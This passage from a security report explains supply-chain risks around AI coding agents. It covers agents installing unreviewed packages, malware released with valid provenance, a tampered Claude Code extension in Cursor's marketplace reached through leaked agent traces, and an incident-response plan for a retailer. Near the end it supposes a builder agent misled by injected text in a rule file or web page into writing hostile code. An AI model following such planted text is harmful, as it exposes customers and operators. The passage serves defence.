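Agents can make such a flaw more serious by installing many packages that nobody has looked at. Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's. Adebayo (2026), in *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks*, reports that Bloom stopped a customer's agent from installing one of the exposed packages, which was open to takeover but had not necessarily been tampered with.

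In other cases, attackers did publish malware with valid attestations. On 1 June, someone used a compromised maintainer's account to release more than 30 Red Hat packages containing the Miasma worm. The provenance correctly recorded a temporary branch, but nobody checked it (Proulx, 2026, *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*). A rule that accepted releases only from the protected main branch would have rejected those packages. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another compromised package with valid provenance in September.

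Checks on origin therefore have to be combined with checks on content. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) announced that maintainers who hold a release for approval can approve it only after a malware scan finishes. Attestations are still useful because they can rule out builds from unexpected places and show investigators where to start.

### The tampered Claude Code extension

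On 29 October 2026, an attacker placed malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's extension marketplace. The attack stemmed from poorly protected records of coding agents' work, known as traces. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* explains that the company had shared traces, mostly from 2025, with Fireworks, which runs AI models for other companies. The attacker obtained the access key Cursor had issued to Fireworks and copied the traces.

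A few of the traces contained credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used them to get into some of Cursor's internal tools, found more credentials there, and used one to alter the marketplace. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that Fireworks had found unauthorised use of its own credentials on 6 October, 23 days before the malicious extension appeared.

The attacker changed only the cached copies that the marketplace served for download. The original registry, Open VSX, never held the malicious version, so comparing the cached file's hash with the original's would have exposed the tampering.

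Cursor's *Security notice* says the exposure lasted roughly 11 hours, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, and affected at most 5,000 users. The extension tried to set up lasting remote access to the user's computer. Errors in its code and a lack of administrator rights usually prevented this, but the extension still left files behind and sent the attacker details about the machine.

Cursor removed the extension, closed the marketplace, checked the other extensions, replaced its keys and rebuilt the marketplace before reopening it. It advised users to isolate affected machines, remove the remaining files and consider rebuilding the machines. Uninstalling the extension might not be enough, because some of its scripts could keep running. Cursor told users to use a trusted system to replace their credentials, since an attacker with access to an infected machine might capture the new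 ones too.

The list of affected files changed during the response. The original notice listed one version of the extension, but Cursor's *セキュリティに関するお知らせ*, the Japanese notice as updated on 30 October, lists two and gives different file hashes. A company that searched only for the first hashes could have missed some copies, so it should repeat the search whenever the list changes.

Cursor later replaced all credentials in use across its internal systems, including those with no sign of exposure, and redeployed its production services. It last saw activity by the attacker on 1 November, three days after removing the extension, and blocked that activity. These details come from Cursor, which has a reason to present its response well, although it also hired outside investigators. For other companies, the clearest lesson is to treat agent transcripts as sensitive data, because a provenance record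 that contains passwords could lead to another compromise.

### Tracing a bad template at the retailer

Suppose the retailer has 120 generated agents in service and discovers that version 7 of its template contains a hostile line of code. The permissions are correct, so the comparison with the approved form found nothing. The security team searches the provenance records for version 7's hash and finds 18 agents, including the refund agent. It rebuilds those 18 and leaves the other 102 running.

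Without records, all 120 agents are suspect. The team could search their code for the hostile line, but the builder may have reworded it in some of them. At five hours to rebuild and review each agent, the work would take 600 hours instead of 90. Partial records still help. If 20 agents had no record and a search of the records found 15 matches among the other 100, the team would have to treat 35 agents as suspect.

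The response could go as follows:

1. **Stop builds.** The team blocks version 7, pauses the builder and stops new deployments. It also pauses the 18 agents or cuts their network access once it has identified them. A delay in refund notices is usually better than continued access to customer data.
2. **Preserve records.** Before anyone cleans up, the team copies the logs, containers, memory and settings to storage that the builder cannot reach. It also suspends automatic deletion, because disposable workspaces and expiring memory entries may take evidence with them.
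3. **Find affected artefacts.** The search for version 7 comes first. The team then looks for anything the builder carried over from those 18 builds, such as a note in shared memory. If three other agents used such a note, the list grows to 21.
4. **Revoke credentials.** The team replaces every credential that the hostile code could have reached, working from a clean machine. If a thief may already be using one, the team should revoke it at once, without waiting for the search to finish.
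5. **Rebuild from clean inputs.** The builder starts again from a reviewed template, the approved forms and verified packages. Its output may differ from the old code even where nothing was wrong, so each rebuilt agent needs a full review and the normal tests.
6. **Check memory and templates before restarting.** The team restores memory from before the first use of version 7, removes copies of the template from other projects, and repeats its prompt-injection tests. It then restarts a few agents and watches their logs before restarting the rest.

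The team should also find out how the line got into version 7. The template's record should show who proposed and approved the change and which session produced it. If the builder wrote the line, whatever misled the builder may still be in a rule file or a web page, and the rebuilt agents could have the same flaw.

A company can practise the search by picking an old template version at random, timing how long the team takes to list every agent built from it, and checking the list against a few agents whose history is known. Speed can also matter legally. Birkholz and colleagues note that the European Union's NIS2 directive, which covers organisations in essential and important sectors, sets a limit of 24 hours for the first notification of an incident and 72 hours for an assessment.
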